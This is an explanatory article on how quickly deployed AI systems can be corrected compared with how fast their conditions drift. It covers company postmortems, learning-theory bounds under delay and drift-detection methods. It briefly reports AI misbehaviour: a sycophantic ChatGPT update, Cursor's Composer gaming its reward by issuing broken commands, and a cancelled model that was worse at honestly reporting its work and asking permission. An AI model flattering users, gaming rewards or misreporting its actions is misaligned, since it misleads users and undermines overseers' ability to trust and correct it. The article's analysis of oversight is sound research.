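# When the world changes faster than oversight can correct deployed AI

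## How a deployed AI system is corrected, and what can change in the meantime

An AI system is deployed once people outside the team that built it use it or are affected by its decisions. Examples include a chatbot open to the public, a model that scores loan applications, and a filter that screens posts on a social network. Developers test these systems before release, but they can't test every use, and some faults appear only after release. So part of a deployed system's safety comes from trial and error. People see it fail, and someone changes its training, filters or rules so that it fails less often.

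Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish oversight from control. Control prevents failures before or while the system acts, whereas oversight mostly finds them afterwards and gets them fixed. Correction latency is the time from the start of a fault until a working fix is in use. During that time, the faulty system keeps operating, and its users, attackers and surroundings keep changing. Whether trial and error can keep a system safe depends largely on how quickly faults are corrected compared with how quickly these conditions change.

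### From first fault to fix

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has published dated accounts of several corrections. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes one involving the company's programming assistant. On 26 March 2026, engineers shipped a change to make it cheaper and faster to resume an idle session. The software was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, after an hour's pause, but a bug made it delete the reasoning at every later turn too. The model kept working with less and less record of the reasons for its earlier actions, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive.

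The fault was hard to notice at first because the complaints looked much like ordinary ones, people were still complaining about an earlier fault, and the company's own tests didn't reproduce the problem. Engineers then needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause, because the change had passed human and automated code review and several layers of testing, and two unrelated experiments happened to hide the bug from staff. They released the fix on 10 April, fifteen days after the fault began.

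Deciding to fix the bug took almost no time, since nobody wanted it. Deciding to reverse another change described in the same account took far longer. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning the model does, to cut long waits. Users soon said that the model felt less intelligent. The company tried notices and a clearer settings menu before it restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days after the change. The setting was trivial to switch back, but the company spent the month working out whether the trade-off was wrong.

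Deploying a fix can also be slow. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that began on 5 August 2025 and at first sent 0.8% of one model's requests to the wrong servers. The company opened an investigation only in late August, partly because its privacy rules limit which conversations engineers may read. A routine change on 29 August made the error worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. Engineers deployed a fix on 4 September, but the rollout to the company's own platforms and Google's cloud took until 16 September, and Amazon's cloud still did not have it. The company took roughly three weeks to notice the problem, one week to diagnose it and build a fix, and twelve days to roll it out on those first platforms.

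A developer can reduce some of the delay in correcting a model by preparing beforehand. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) borrow a four-part routine from cybersecurity: preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up. Preparation means deciding, before an incident, who may restrict a model and at what threshold. For failures that spread quickly, they suggest automatic restrictions. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before much depended on either. They worry that companies will hesitate more once customers have built on a model. None of these measures work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

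### Kinds of fix and their speeds

The quickest fix is usually to edit the standing instructions, a text that the developer places before every conversation. In April 2025, OpenAI found that an update had made ChatGPT flatter its users. It changed the instructions the same night, then spent about 24 hours rolling back the update (OpenAI, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). But instructions are imprecise and can have unintended effects. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added one that capped the length of its model's answers, after weeks of testing had shown no problems. A broader test then showed a 3% drop in performance, and the company removed the instruction four days after adding it.

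Rollback means replacing a faulty version with an earlier one, without training anything. It suits faults the developer introduced, as in all the cases so far. It helps much less when the world has changed, because the earlier version is even more out of date.

A separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs can catch content such as malware or the genome of a virus. The developer can update the filter without changing the main model, so the delay comes mainly from getting examples of the new abuse and checking that the filter doesn't block too much other content.

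Retraining the model itself varies most in speed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, about one every ten weeks. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most providers release a new model every few months, but that their company, the code-editor maker Cursor, needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version of its autocomplete model and collect the data for the next. The cycle takes about five hours for Composer, Cursor's larger coding model, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Both Cursor models do narrow work for users who react almost at once, so these cycle times look more like a lower bound for general chatbots than a forecast.

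Retraining can also introduce new faults. OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model, though less prone to shirking work than its predecessor, was worse at reporting honestly what it had done and at asking permission (Pearl, 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, citing a Wall Street Journal report). The latency therefore includes the time spent testing and the time lost when a candidate fails.

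A written policy sets out how a system should behave or who may use it. Changing it takes as long as the people responsible need to agree, and the new text has no effect until someone builds it into instructions, filters or training. OpenAI's published rules already discouraged flattery when the company released an update that made its model more flattering, but its release checks didn't include a test for flattery.

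### How feedback becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning, a reward signal scores each of a model's answers, and the training program adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score can come from user reactions. Jackson and colleagues give a simplified version for autocomplete, in which the reward is 0.75 if the programmer accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the programmer rejects it, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25. This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to suggest nothing when *p* is lower.

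A five-hour cycle corrects faults quickly but can also introduce them quickly, because the scores don't always measure what people want. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it would probably fail, because the training program discarded examples with broken commands instead of penalising them. Jackson and colleagues fixed this by counting the broken commands as failures.

Feedback is delayed at several points along this path. Users of Composer typically react within an hour, but its makers expect that gap to grow to several hours as the model takes on longer jobs. The time it takes to learn whether an output was right is called the label delay. If a human expert must supply the right answer, Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, warn that the expert may be too slow, and that the cases sent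 for labelling may be out of date by the time the labels come back. Individual reactions are noisy, so developers pool many of them before training on them. Some feedback is used to test models instead of to reward them. For example, the safety report for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) includes an evaluation on cases that users had flagged.

The longest wait in correcting a deployed model may be for the next training run. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless fault from discovery to correction. In November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1, staff saw that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%. They found the cause only with GPT-5.4, months later. A reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of the uses of "goblin",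 but the habit had spread beyond it, probably in part because the model's own outputs went back into its training data. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so although OpenAI removed the reward, it had to rely on an added instruction for the new model. A dangerous habit would presumably have drawn attention sooner, but the correction could still have come too late for the same training run.

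### What changes in the meantime

Drift is change over time in the data a deployed system receives or the situations it operates in. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, use the example of a model that predicts a patient's illness, *y*, from their symptoms, *x*. Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, P(*x*), while the relationship between inputs and right answers, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. This happens if a clinic starts to see many more patients with coughs, but any given set of symptoms still points to the same illness as before. Concept drift is a change in P(*y* | *x*), which happens if a new strain appears and symptoms that used to mean a cold now mean something else.

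Usage varies. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) follows most of the field in applying "concept drift" to both, and calls the narrower kind "real". The distinction matters for correction because a model that learned the right answers broadly enough can, in principle, still answer well after covariate shift. Under real concept drift, its old answers become wrong however well it learned them. Something close to covariate shift has happened with ChatGPT. In 2025, OpenAI noticed that people were asking it for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, a use OpenAI had not made a focus of its safety work.

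Drift also varies in its timing. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) describes each drift by a start point, an end point and the width between them. A sudden change has a width of zero, and Khan and Sadaoui mention the effect of the COVID-19 pandemic on what people bought. In a gradual change, old and new patterns coexist for a while before the new one takes over. In a recurring change, an old pattern returns, as holiday shopping does every year, and an earlier version of a model may be what its developer needs.

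The cause of drift matters as much as its shape. Some people change the world without thinking about the AI system, as when a new tax alters what people buy, while opponents of the system change it deliberately. Fraudsters, for example, have moved from stolen card numbers to virtual cards and bots. Each new defence gives them a reason to change tactics again, so faster correction may speed up this kind of drift.

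Using an AI system can also change the world it operates in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that influence what they predict. In an example from *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a bank that scores applicants on certain financial features gives them a reason to adjust those features, until the score no longer works. The usual response is to retrain the model, but the retrained model changes people's behaviour again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions repeated retraining settles at a point where the model fits the world it produces, but outside those conditions it may not settle.

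These causes can be hard to tell apart from the data alone. Barboza and colleagues imagine a hospital whose patients become more severely ill. Sicker patients get the treatment more often and recover less often, so the recorded link between treatment and recovery shifts even though the treatment works as well as before. A developer who retrained the model on those records could teach it something false about the treatment.

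### Drift rate times latency

The drift rate *v* multiplied by the correction latency *L* gives how much the world changes before a fix takes effect. A practical unit for this change is the share of cases that the deployed system now gets wrong.

A hypothetical filter at first catches all of the 1,000 abusive messages sent through a service each day. Every day, another 0.5% of those messages switch to a wording that the filter misses. If *v* is that daily rate and *L* is the number of days until a fix arrives, the share of daily messages being missed when the fix arrives is *vL*. The total number missed before the fix is the area under a rising line, 1,000 × ½*vL*².

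| Correction latency | Share missed when the fix lands | Messages missed by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5% | 2 or 3 |
| 15 days | 7.5% | about 560 |
| 60 days | 30% | 9,000 |

Increasing the latency from 15 days to 60 makes the gap four times as wide and the number of missed messages sixteen times as large. The table is based on the optimistic assumption that each fix closes the gap completely. If staff collected their examples on day 9 and released the fix on day 15, the fix would already be six days out of date, and 3% of messages would still get through. The multiplication does not work for sudden drift. If half the senders switched wording overnight, the gap would immediately be 50%, and the latency would determine only how many days the filter kept missing 500 messages a day.

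How serious those numbers are depends on whether anyone can undo the harm. If the missed messages are insults that moderators can delete, with an apology to the recipient, the total in the last column roughly measures the harm, and a shorter latency reduces it at least proportionately. Companies can often make amends for such harm. Anthropic, for example, reset its subscribers' usage limits after the faults of spring 2026. Appeals against automated decisions and payment for losses work the same way.

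Irreversible harm requires a different calculation. Suppose that one missed message in 10,000, independently of the others, leads to something nobody can repair, such as a death. With a latency of 15 days, the chance of this happening at least once is about 5.5% in a single cycle and about 67% over twenty cycles, or 300 days. Cutting the latency to one day lowers the 300-day chance to about 7%, but none of the 300 fixes in that period would reverse the damage if it occurred. The developer therefore has to estimate how much harm one failure can do before anyone notices it and limit that harm in advance, which in Manheim and Homewood's terms is control.

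## The error that drift and delay force on any learner

In the last example, every fix closed the filter's gap completely. A real fix leaves some error, because the people who build it learn from past messages while the senders keep changing theirs. Learning theory, the mathematics of how well a procedure can do with limited data, sets limits on how small this error can be. There, a learner is any procedure that turns past observations into a decision about the next case. This includes both an algorithm that updates itself every minute and a company that retrains its model every few months.

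### How far back to look

If the world doesn't change, a learner should use all its data, and its error goes to zero as the data accumulate. When the world drifts, old observations become stale, but discarding them leaves the learner with less data. It therefore has to choose a window, the number *r* of most recent observations it trains on.

Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the resulting error in two. The statistical error comes from having few observations and shrinks as the window grows. The drift error comes from using observations that no longer describe the present, and it tends to grow with the window. In their setting the learner gets one observation per step, and the observations are independent of each other. Δ is the most that the distribution can change from one observation to the next. If Δ is 0.0001, no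 event becomes more than 0.01 percentage points likelier or less likely in one step. The learner picks a rule from some family, such as all straight-line boundaries between two classes, and the error is roughly how much worse that rule does on current cases than the best rule in the family. It is at most of order

√(ν/*r*) + *r*Δ,

where ν is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns the family can fit (3 for straight lines in a plane).

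To see how this behaves, set ν and all the hidden constants to 1, so that the error is 1/√*r* + *r*Δ. One more observation lowers the statistical error by about 1/(2*r*^(3/2)) and raises the drift error by Δ. The best window is where these are equal, at *r* = (2Δ)^(−2/3). There the statistical error is (2Δ)^(1/3), the drift error is half of that, and the total is about 1.9 × Δ^(1/3). For Δ = 0.0001 the best window is about 292 observations:

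| Window | Statistical error | Drift error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.141 | 0.005 | 0.146 |
| 292 | 0.059 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
| 5,000 | 0.014 | 0.500 | 0.514 |

A learner that kept every observation would soon do worse than one that kept only the last 50. The error grows with the cube root of the drift rate, so drift must be eight times slower to halve the error.

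In general, no method can avoid the cube root. David Helmbold and Philip Long started this line of work in the early 1990s, and Peter Bartlett studied the case where the change per step never exceeds a fixed Δ. Long proved in 1998 that an error of order (νΔ)^(1/3) is achievable for yes-or-no classifiers, and Mazzetto and Upfal note that this rate is tight. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) gives the corresponding limit for a simpler task, estimating the current probabilities of *k* possible outcomes. Every algorithm for this task has an expected error of at least order (*k*Δ)^(1/3) on some drifting sequence.

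Cleaner labels reduce the error. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) studies pure concept drift, with no covariate shift, in a setting where labels are never wrong and some rule in the family is always exactly right. The statistical error then falls roughly like 1/*r* instead of 1/√*r*, and the best total error is of order √(νΔ). With constants at 1 and Δ = 0.0001, the best window shrinks to 100 observations and the error to 0.02. Hanneke and colleagues also recount a proof by Helmbold and Long that, even in this setting, no algorithm can keep its error below ε for common families such as flat boundaries and rectangles once the drift per step exceeds a certain multiple of ε².

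Some of these guarantees are for algorithms that would take far too long to run. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2026) tries to give a faster algorithm for flat boundaries when labels are sometimes wrong. With this noise, the bound on the extra error again includes a cube root: it is of order Δ^(1/3)/γ, where γ measures how far cases lie from the boundary.

Mazzetto and Upfal's main result is an algorithm that chooses a window without knowing Δ, the drift rate, which nobody running a deployed system knows. It starts with a window of one observation and keeps doubling it, each time comparing the most recent *r* observations with the most recent 2*r*. When the two samples differ by more than chance would explain, it stops and keeps the shorter window. The resulting error is within a constant factor of the error with the best window, apart from a negligible logarithmic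 term. The constant is not small (the proof inflates the statistical error 21-fold), but not knowing the drift rate doesn't change how the error grows.

### What a delay adds

Mazzetto and Upfal assume that the learner can use every past observation at once. Suppose instead that the truth about each case arrives only after *D* further cases have come in. The learner's window then covers cases between *D* and *D* + *r* steps back, and the oldest of them can differ from the present by up to (*D* + *r*)Δ. The error becomes

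1/√*r* + *r*Δ + *D*Δ.

This step extends their argument directly but is not a theorem in their paper. If the drift goes steadily in one direction, the extra *D*Δ is actual error and not just a loose upper bound, because the newest usable case is already *D*Δ out of date and every older one is worse. This term doesn't depend on the window *r*, so no choice of window can remove it. With Δ = 0.0001 and *D* = 1,000, the best window is still about 292, but the error rises from about 0.088 to about 0.188. With noise-free labels, as in Hanneke and colleagues' setting, the error would still rise by the same amount, from 0.02 to 0.12.

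This result depends on the drift being steadily in one direction. If each small change were equally likely to go either way, most would cancel, and after 1,000 steps the world would typically have moved about 0.003 instead of 0.1.

More data doesn't reduce the delay term. Suppose a service drifts by 1% a day and its labels take ten days to arrive. With 100 labelled cases a day, Δ is 0.0001 and *D* is 1,000, as above. With 10,000 cases a day, Δ is a hundredth as large, and the error from the window falls from 0.088 to 0.019. But ten days now hold 100,000 cases, so *D*Δ is still 0.1. In general, *D*Δ is the drift rate per day times the delay in days, the same product *vL* as in the filter example, so having more users doesn't change it.

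For a deployed model, *D* should cover the whole delay between the newest training example and the moment of use, including labelling, training, testing and rollout. *D* also grows between releases. If a new version comes out every *C* cases, the model in use is on average another *C*/2 cases out of date.

Updating on each late label as soon as it arrives does not solve the problem. *DT-GOL* (2026), a paper on online learning with label delay, describes such a model as anchored to the distribution of *L* steps ago while it has to predict today's cases. The paper proposes inferring the shift from the inputs that have arrived since then, which requires no labels. This can work when the inputs reflect the change. Under pure concept drift, the inputs look the same as before, so the change shows up only in the late labels.

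When a change has a beginning and an end, one can divide the delay by the width of the change. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) builds its experiments around this ratio. At 0.25, which it classes as safe, a label arrives before the new pattern has replaced the one that produced it. At 1 the labels reflect a mixture of old and new, and at 2 the old pattern has gone before its labels arrive. For a change spread over 10,000 observations, these ratios correspond to delays of 2,500, 10,000 and 20,000 observations. The cut-offs are design choices, so they don't establish that a ratio of 0.25 is safe in practice. If a change replaces the old pattern entirely over *W* observations, Δ is about 1/*W*, so *D*Δ in the formula above is about *D*/*W*, which is the same ratio. A sudden change has almost no width, so even a short delay gives a high ratio.

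### Chasing a moving target

The bounds so far assume a limit on how much the world can change per observation. Online convex optimisation, another branch of the theory, drops that assumption and treats learning as a game against an opponent. In each of *T* rounds, the learner picks a point in a bounded region, such as the threshold at which a filter blocks a message. The opponent's loss function for that round then determines the learner's loss. The functions are convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, so following the slope downhill never leads to a low point that isn't the lowest.

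Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of a comparator. For static regret, the comparator is the best single choice in hindsight, which is a poor yardstick if the right threshold keeps moving. Dynamic regret uses a comparator that may change its choice every round:

dynamic regret = Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − Σ *f*ₜ(*u*ₜ),

where *f*ₜ is the loss function in round *t*, *x*ₜ the learner's choice and *u*ₜ the comparator's. A comparator that could jump anywhere at no cost would be impossible to match, so the bounds depend on its path length *P*, the total distance it moves. If the comparator's threshold goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and back to 0.4, *P* is 0.4.

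Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, add delayed feedback to this game. Their algorithm runs several copies of gradient descent, the standard method of taking small steps downhill, and lets each copy apply feedback whenever it arrives. The copies use different step sizes because the right size depends on *P*, which the learner doesn't know. A weighting scheme then favours the copies that have done best on the feedback so far. A million rounds need only 12 copies. For average delay *d*, the dynamic regret is at most of order

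√(*d*(*P* + 1)*T*).

They also prove a lower bound of the same form, with the maximum delay in place of the average. The two bounds match when most delays are about as long as the longest one.

Suppose the comparator moves at a constant speed *s*, so that *P* = *sT*. Dividing the bound by *T* gives an average excess loss of order √(*d*(*s* + 1/*T*)). For any fixed delay *d*, this goes to zero as *T* grows if the world is still (*s* = 0), but if the world is moving it levels off at about √(*ds*), and running the system longer no longer helps.

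These bounds establish how the worst-case loss grows with delay and speed, but their constants are too loose for exact forecasts. With *d* = 1,000, *s* = 0.0001 and losses scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the lower bound implies that an opponent can force an average excess of at least 0.079 per round. The upper bound is about 5, which is more than the largest possible excess.

Feedback becomes nearly worthless when the maximum delay is longer than the comparator needs to cross the region. At speed 0.0001, crossing takes 20,000 rounds. With a longer maximum delay, Wan and colleagues' opponent can force an average excess of about 0.71 per round on any algorithm. A learner that ignored all feedback and stayed in the middle would have an average excess of at most 1 per round.

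### Why one cost is linear and the other a square root

Under steady drift, the error was proportional to delay times speed. In the game, it is proportional to the square root of that product, which is larger when the product is below 1. For example, the square root of 0.1 is about 0.32.

The difference comes from what may change between rounds. In the window model, the whole distribution moves by at most Δ per step, so information from *D* steps ago is wrong by at most *D*Δ. In the game, only the comparator has to move slowly. The losses can jump between rounds, so old feedback may be irrelevant to the current round.

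Wan and colleagues' proof of the lower bound uses this freedom. Their opponent divides the game into blocks as long as the delay. At the start of each block, it tosses a coin to decide whether the losses will favour high or low choices for the whole block. The learner receives no feedback about a block until the block is over, so on average its choices gain nothing. Over *T*/*d* tosses, one side usually comes up about √(*T*/*d*) more times than the other. The comparator is chosen in hindsight, so it can take that side throughout. Each block lasts *d* rounds, so the comparator gains about *d* × √(*T*/*d*) = √(*dT*).

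The argument so far covers a comparator that never moves. To use up the path length, the opponent starts again each time the comparator has had time to cross the region, which in the example is every 20,000 rounds, or 20 tosses. The average surplus in 20 tosses is about 3.5, so the comparator gains about 0.18 per round whatever the learner does.

Other results fit this explanation. *Delayed Feedback in Online Non-Convex Optimization* (Lara and Vega, 2025) obtains a bound of order *d*√(*TV*) for a broad class of losses, where *d* is the delay and *V* is the path length of the best choices. For losses that also flatten out near the best choice, the bound is *dV*. *Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) has both kinds of term in one bound. One term is the path length times the largest number of feedback reports outstanding at once, and another contains the square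 root of path length times total delay. The square-root term dominates when delay times speed is small.

The cause of the drift determines which of the two models is closer to a deployed system. A slow change in what people ask a chatbot looks more like the window model, where halving the correction latency halves the delay term. Fraudsters who switch methods as soon as a defence catches up look more like the coin-tossing opponent, against whom halving the loss would require cutting the latency to a quarter.

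### Forecasts, early signals and lasting effects

Several papers from 2026 examine whether a learner can avoid some of the regret that delay causes. One way is to predict the feedback that hasn't arrived, as the algorithm in *Dynamic Optimistic Constrained OCO with Memory via Delay Equivalence* (Abdullah, Elayoubi and colleagues, 2026) does. The algorithm's regret depends on the size of the forecasting errors instead of the number of rounds. If the forecasts are perfect, total regret stays below a constant no matter how many rounds there are. Even with useless forecasts, it grows more slowly than the number of rounds, provided the path length does too. However, the bound depends more heavily on the delay, which enters to the power 3/2 instead of 1/2.

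Under steady drift, no window removes *D*Δ, but a learner that knew the drift's direction and speed could extrapolate and remove much of this error. Holiday shopping is predictable enough for this, but an attacker's next move usually isn't, because attackers benefit from being hard to predict.

A learner can also use early signals. A shop that recommends products sees clicks within seconds and purchases days later. *Pooling and Drift in Delayed Bandits* (Baghi, 2026) studies learners that see the result only of the action they took. If a purchase depends on the recommendation only through the customer's immediate reaction, the learner can use one late purchase to learn about every product that could have produced that reaction. In a simulation with 200 products and six kinds of reaction, this pooling cut regret by 68% compared with a well-tuned standard method when the delay was 10 rounds,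 but by only 32% when it was 200.

Baghi also proves that pooling can't remove the regret caused by delay. Even a learner that received the exact losses of every action from *d* rounds ago would have regret of at least order √(*dE*) on some sequence of losses, where *E* limits how far the losses move during the wait. This is static regret, measured against the best single action, so unlike the result for moving comparators, it doesn't imply a permanent loss per round. But it does show that delay can cause error even when feedback is complete, so a developer with perfect information about last month could still make mistakes because it lacks information about this month.

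A related difficulty, called memory in the theory, arises when decisions have lasting effects, for instance when users react to a product's behavior over the past few weeks and not just today. Abdullah and colleagues treat memory as a kind of delay, because if a decision affects the next *m* rounds, the learner can't know its full loss until those rounds are over. Qiu and colleagues convert both delay and memory into a penalty for changing one's decision. Their algorithm keeps its current decision until the evidence for changing it outweighs the penalty, which rises with the number of outstanding reports. In the worst case, doubling the delay raises regret by about 41%, whereas doubling the memory length doubles it.

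### Where the assumptions fail

The lower bounds describe the worst case. For every learner, some sequence of events does this much damage, but ordinary changes in usage may do much less. For attacks, though, some of the upper bounds are too optimistic. Abdullah and colleagues, like Baghi, assume an oblivious opponent, who fixes all the losses in advance, whereas someone probing a chatbot for weaknesses adapts to its responses.

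The window bounds also assume independent observations. A thousand messages from one coordinated campaign may carry little more information than a handful, so the statistical error is larger than it would be for a thousand independent messages. Lengthening the window to compensate increases drift error.

Convexity is a strong assumption too, because the losses used to train neural networks are not convex. Lara and Vega relax it by allowing losses that aren't bowl-shaped, as long as the downhill slope at any point leads, on the whole, towards the best choice. This still rules out low points where a learner could get stuck before reaching the best choice. Their general bound grows in proportion to the delay instead of its square root. Because of these conditions on the loss, the guarantees apply more directly to simple parts of a system, such as a filter's threshold, than to a whole language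 model. The lower bounds carry over better, because if a learner has to cope with both convex and non-convex losses, its opponent can still choose the convex ones.

### Why low regret does not rule out a disaster

Regret is summed over rounds, so a good round can make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for lost sales or insults that can be deleted, but it works for safety only in a low-stakes setting, where no failure within one correction cycle can do irrecoverable damage.

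Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake is too harmful. The usual goal is sublinear regret, which means that total regret may grow without limit as long as the average per round goes to zero. Instead of a sum, they use the product of each round's probability of avoiding catastrophe (any irreparable harm), which gives the chance of getting through all the rounds without one.

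The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose a learner's loss in each round is its chance of causing a catastrophe, and the comparator never risks one. Suppose also that the learner's total regret over *T* rounds is √*T*, which is very good by the usual standard, and that the risk is spread evenly over the rounds. The average risk is 10% over 100 rounds and only 1% over 10,000, so the learner appears to be improving. But its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about 1 in 38,000 in the shorter run and about 2 in 10^44 in the longer one. To be safe in this sense, a learner needs its total regret, not just its average regret, to go to zero.

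Trial and error can't achieve this, because an untried action might be excellent or disastrous and the learner can find out only by trying it. Plaut and colleagues therefore let the learner ask a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises a medical AI. They prove that in the worst case any algorithm either keeps asking at a constant rate or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of deciding is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, and advice about one situation carries over to similar ones, both the total regret and the rate of asking can go to zero.

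*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to learners whose actions permanently change their situation. The paper also criticises measuring regret only against what was still possible after the learner's earlier mistakes. In its example, one action leads to high reward for ever and another to low reward for ever. A learner that picks the wrong one scores perfectly on this measure from then on, because nothing it does afterwards makes any difference. The paper also points out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly later.

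Their guarantee improves slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, the number of rounds must grow about four-million-fold to halve the bound on average regret. The mentor in both papers also answers before the learner acts, so the help prevents errors rather than correcting them afterward. In the 2024 paper, the mentor's policy never changes, so the theorem doesn't cover a supervisor whose knowledge is going out of date.

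## How long it takes to notice that something has changed

The algorithms in the previous section keep adjusting whether or not anything has changed. Most companies instead wait for a sign that something is wrong, because every correction takes staff time and testing. The detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it triggers. Statisticians have studied this delay since the 1950s, when manufacturers wanted to know quickly that a machine had begun to make more bad parts.

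### Adding up the evidence

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page proposed a detector called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. Take a model that gets 5% of cases wrong, and an operator who wants to hear quickly if that rises to 10%. For each case whose right answer is known, CUSUM computes a score, the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is at an error rate of 10% than at 5%. An error is twice as likely at 10%, so it scores ln(0.10/0.05) = +0.693. A correct answer is slightly less likely, so it scores ln(0.90/0.95) = −0.054. With *z*ₙ for the score of case *n*, the running total is

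*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *z*ₙ),

and the alarm goes off when *S* passes a threshold.

While the error rate stays at 5%, the average score is −0.017, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 10%, the average is +0.021 and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a year of good performance would leave the total far below zero, and the increase from a new fault would have to make up that deficit before anyone was alerted.

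### False alarms against delay

A high threshold makes false alarms rare but lengthens the delay. A low one does the reverse, and engineers then spend their time looking for faults that don't exist. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that when false alarms are rare, no detector can push its average delay, in the worst case, much below

ln(*A*) / *I*,

and that CUSUM comes close to this limit. *A* is the average number of observations between false alarms, and *I* is the information that each observation carries about the change. For an error rate that goes from *p*₀ to *p*₁,

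*I* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

This is the average CUSUM score after the change, so the formula divides the height of the threshold by the speed of the climb.

Suppose the operator accepts one false alarm per 10,000 cases. Then ln(10,000) = 9.21, and for a doubling from 5% to 10% *I* is 0.0207, so the delay is about 446 labelled cases. At 100 labelled cases a day that takes 4.5 days. The size of the change makes an enormous difference:

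| Error rate after the change (5% before) | Information per case | Cases until the alarm | Days at 100 cases a day | Extra errors by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.00099 | about 9,280 | 93 | 93 |
| 10% | 0.0207 | 446 | 4.5 | 22 |
| 20% | 0.140 | 66 | 0.7 | 10 |
| 50% | 0.830 | 11 | 0.1 | 5 |

A small deterioration does more damage before the alarm than a large one, because as the deterioration gets smaller, the time before the alarm grows faster than the error rate falls. Gradual drift has this problem because it starts small.

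The formula holds in the limit of very rare false alarms, and here it overestimates the delay. With its threshold at 9.21, CUSUM would raise a false alarm only about once in 770,000 cases. Lowering the threshold to about 4.9 raises the rate to once in 10,000 and cuts the average delay to about 200 cases, or two days. That shorter delay assumes the operator knows both error rates in advance. Scores tuned to a jump to 10% work poorly for smaller jumps. Below an error rate of about 7.2% the average score is still negative, so a rise from 5% to 7% takes several times as long to set off the alarm. A delay of 446 cases therefore seems a reasonable figure for planning.

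Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds only about 111 cases to the delay. Companies need false alarms to be rare because they track many error rates at once. At 100 cases a day, one false alarm in 10,000 cases means one every 100 days. A company that tracks 50 such error rates, perhaps one for each type of request, would get a false alarm every two days. To return to one every 100 days overall, it would have to set each detector to one false alarm in 500,000 cases, which would increase the delay from 4.5 days to 6.4.

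### Detectors that don't need to know the new error rate

Machine-learning engineers often use detectors that don't require a guess about how bad things will get. Xu and Klabjan (2020), in *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels*, call DDM, the Drift Detection Method, the most widely used one for concept drift. DDM tracks the error rate *p* over all *n* cases since its last reset, along with *s* = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), the typical size of the chance error in *p*. It also stores *p* and *s* from when their sum was lowest. When the current *p* + *s* exceeds the stored *p* by twice the stored *s*, DDM issues a warning and starts saving cases. When the excess reaches three times the stored *s*, DDM declares a drift, and a new model trained on the saved cases replaces the old one.

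After 1,000 cases at a 5% error rate, *s* is 0.0069 and DDM's alarm level is about 7.1%. If the error rate then doubles, the warning comes after roughly 160 more cases and the alarm after roughly 400. DDM reacts more slowly the longer a system has worked well, because it averages new errors with all the earlier cases. If the error rate doubles after 10,000 cases instead of 1,000, the alarm takes about 960 more cases.

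ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, avoids this problem. It keeps a window of recent results and tries splitting it into older and newer parts at different points. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, ADWIN reports a drift and throws the older part away. Mazzetto and Upfal's method for choosing a training window works on much the same principle.

The error rate can also rise because the mix of cases changes, even if the model treats every kind of case exactly as before. Suppose a fraud detector is right about 90% of frauds and 70% of honest payments. Its error rate is 20% if half of the payments are fraudulent, and 28% if only a tenth are. Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, tested DDM on simulated data with such a classifier. A change in the mix of cases alone raised the share of runs with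 an alarm by up to 70 percentage points. Whether these alarms count as false depends partly on what they are for, since users do meet more errors but there is no new fault for an engineer to find.

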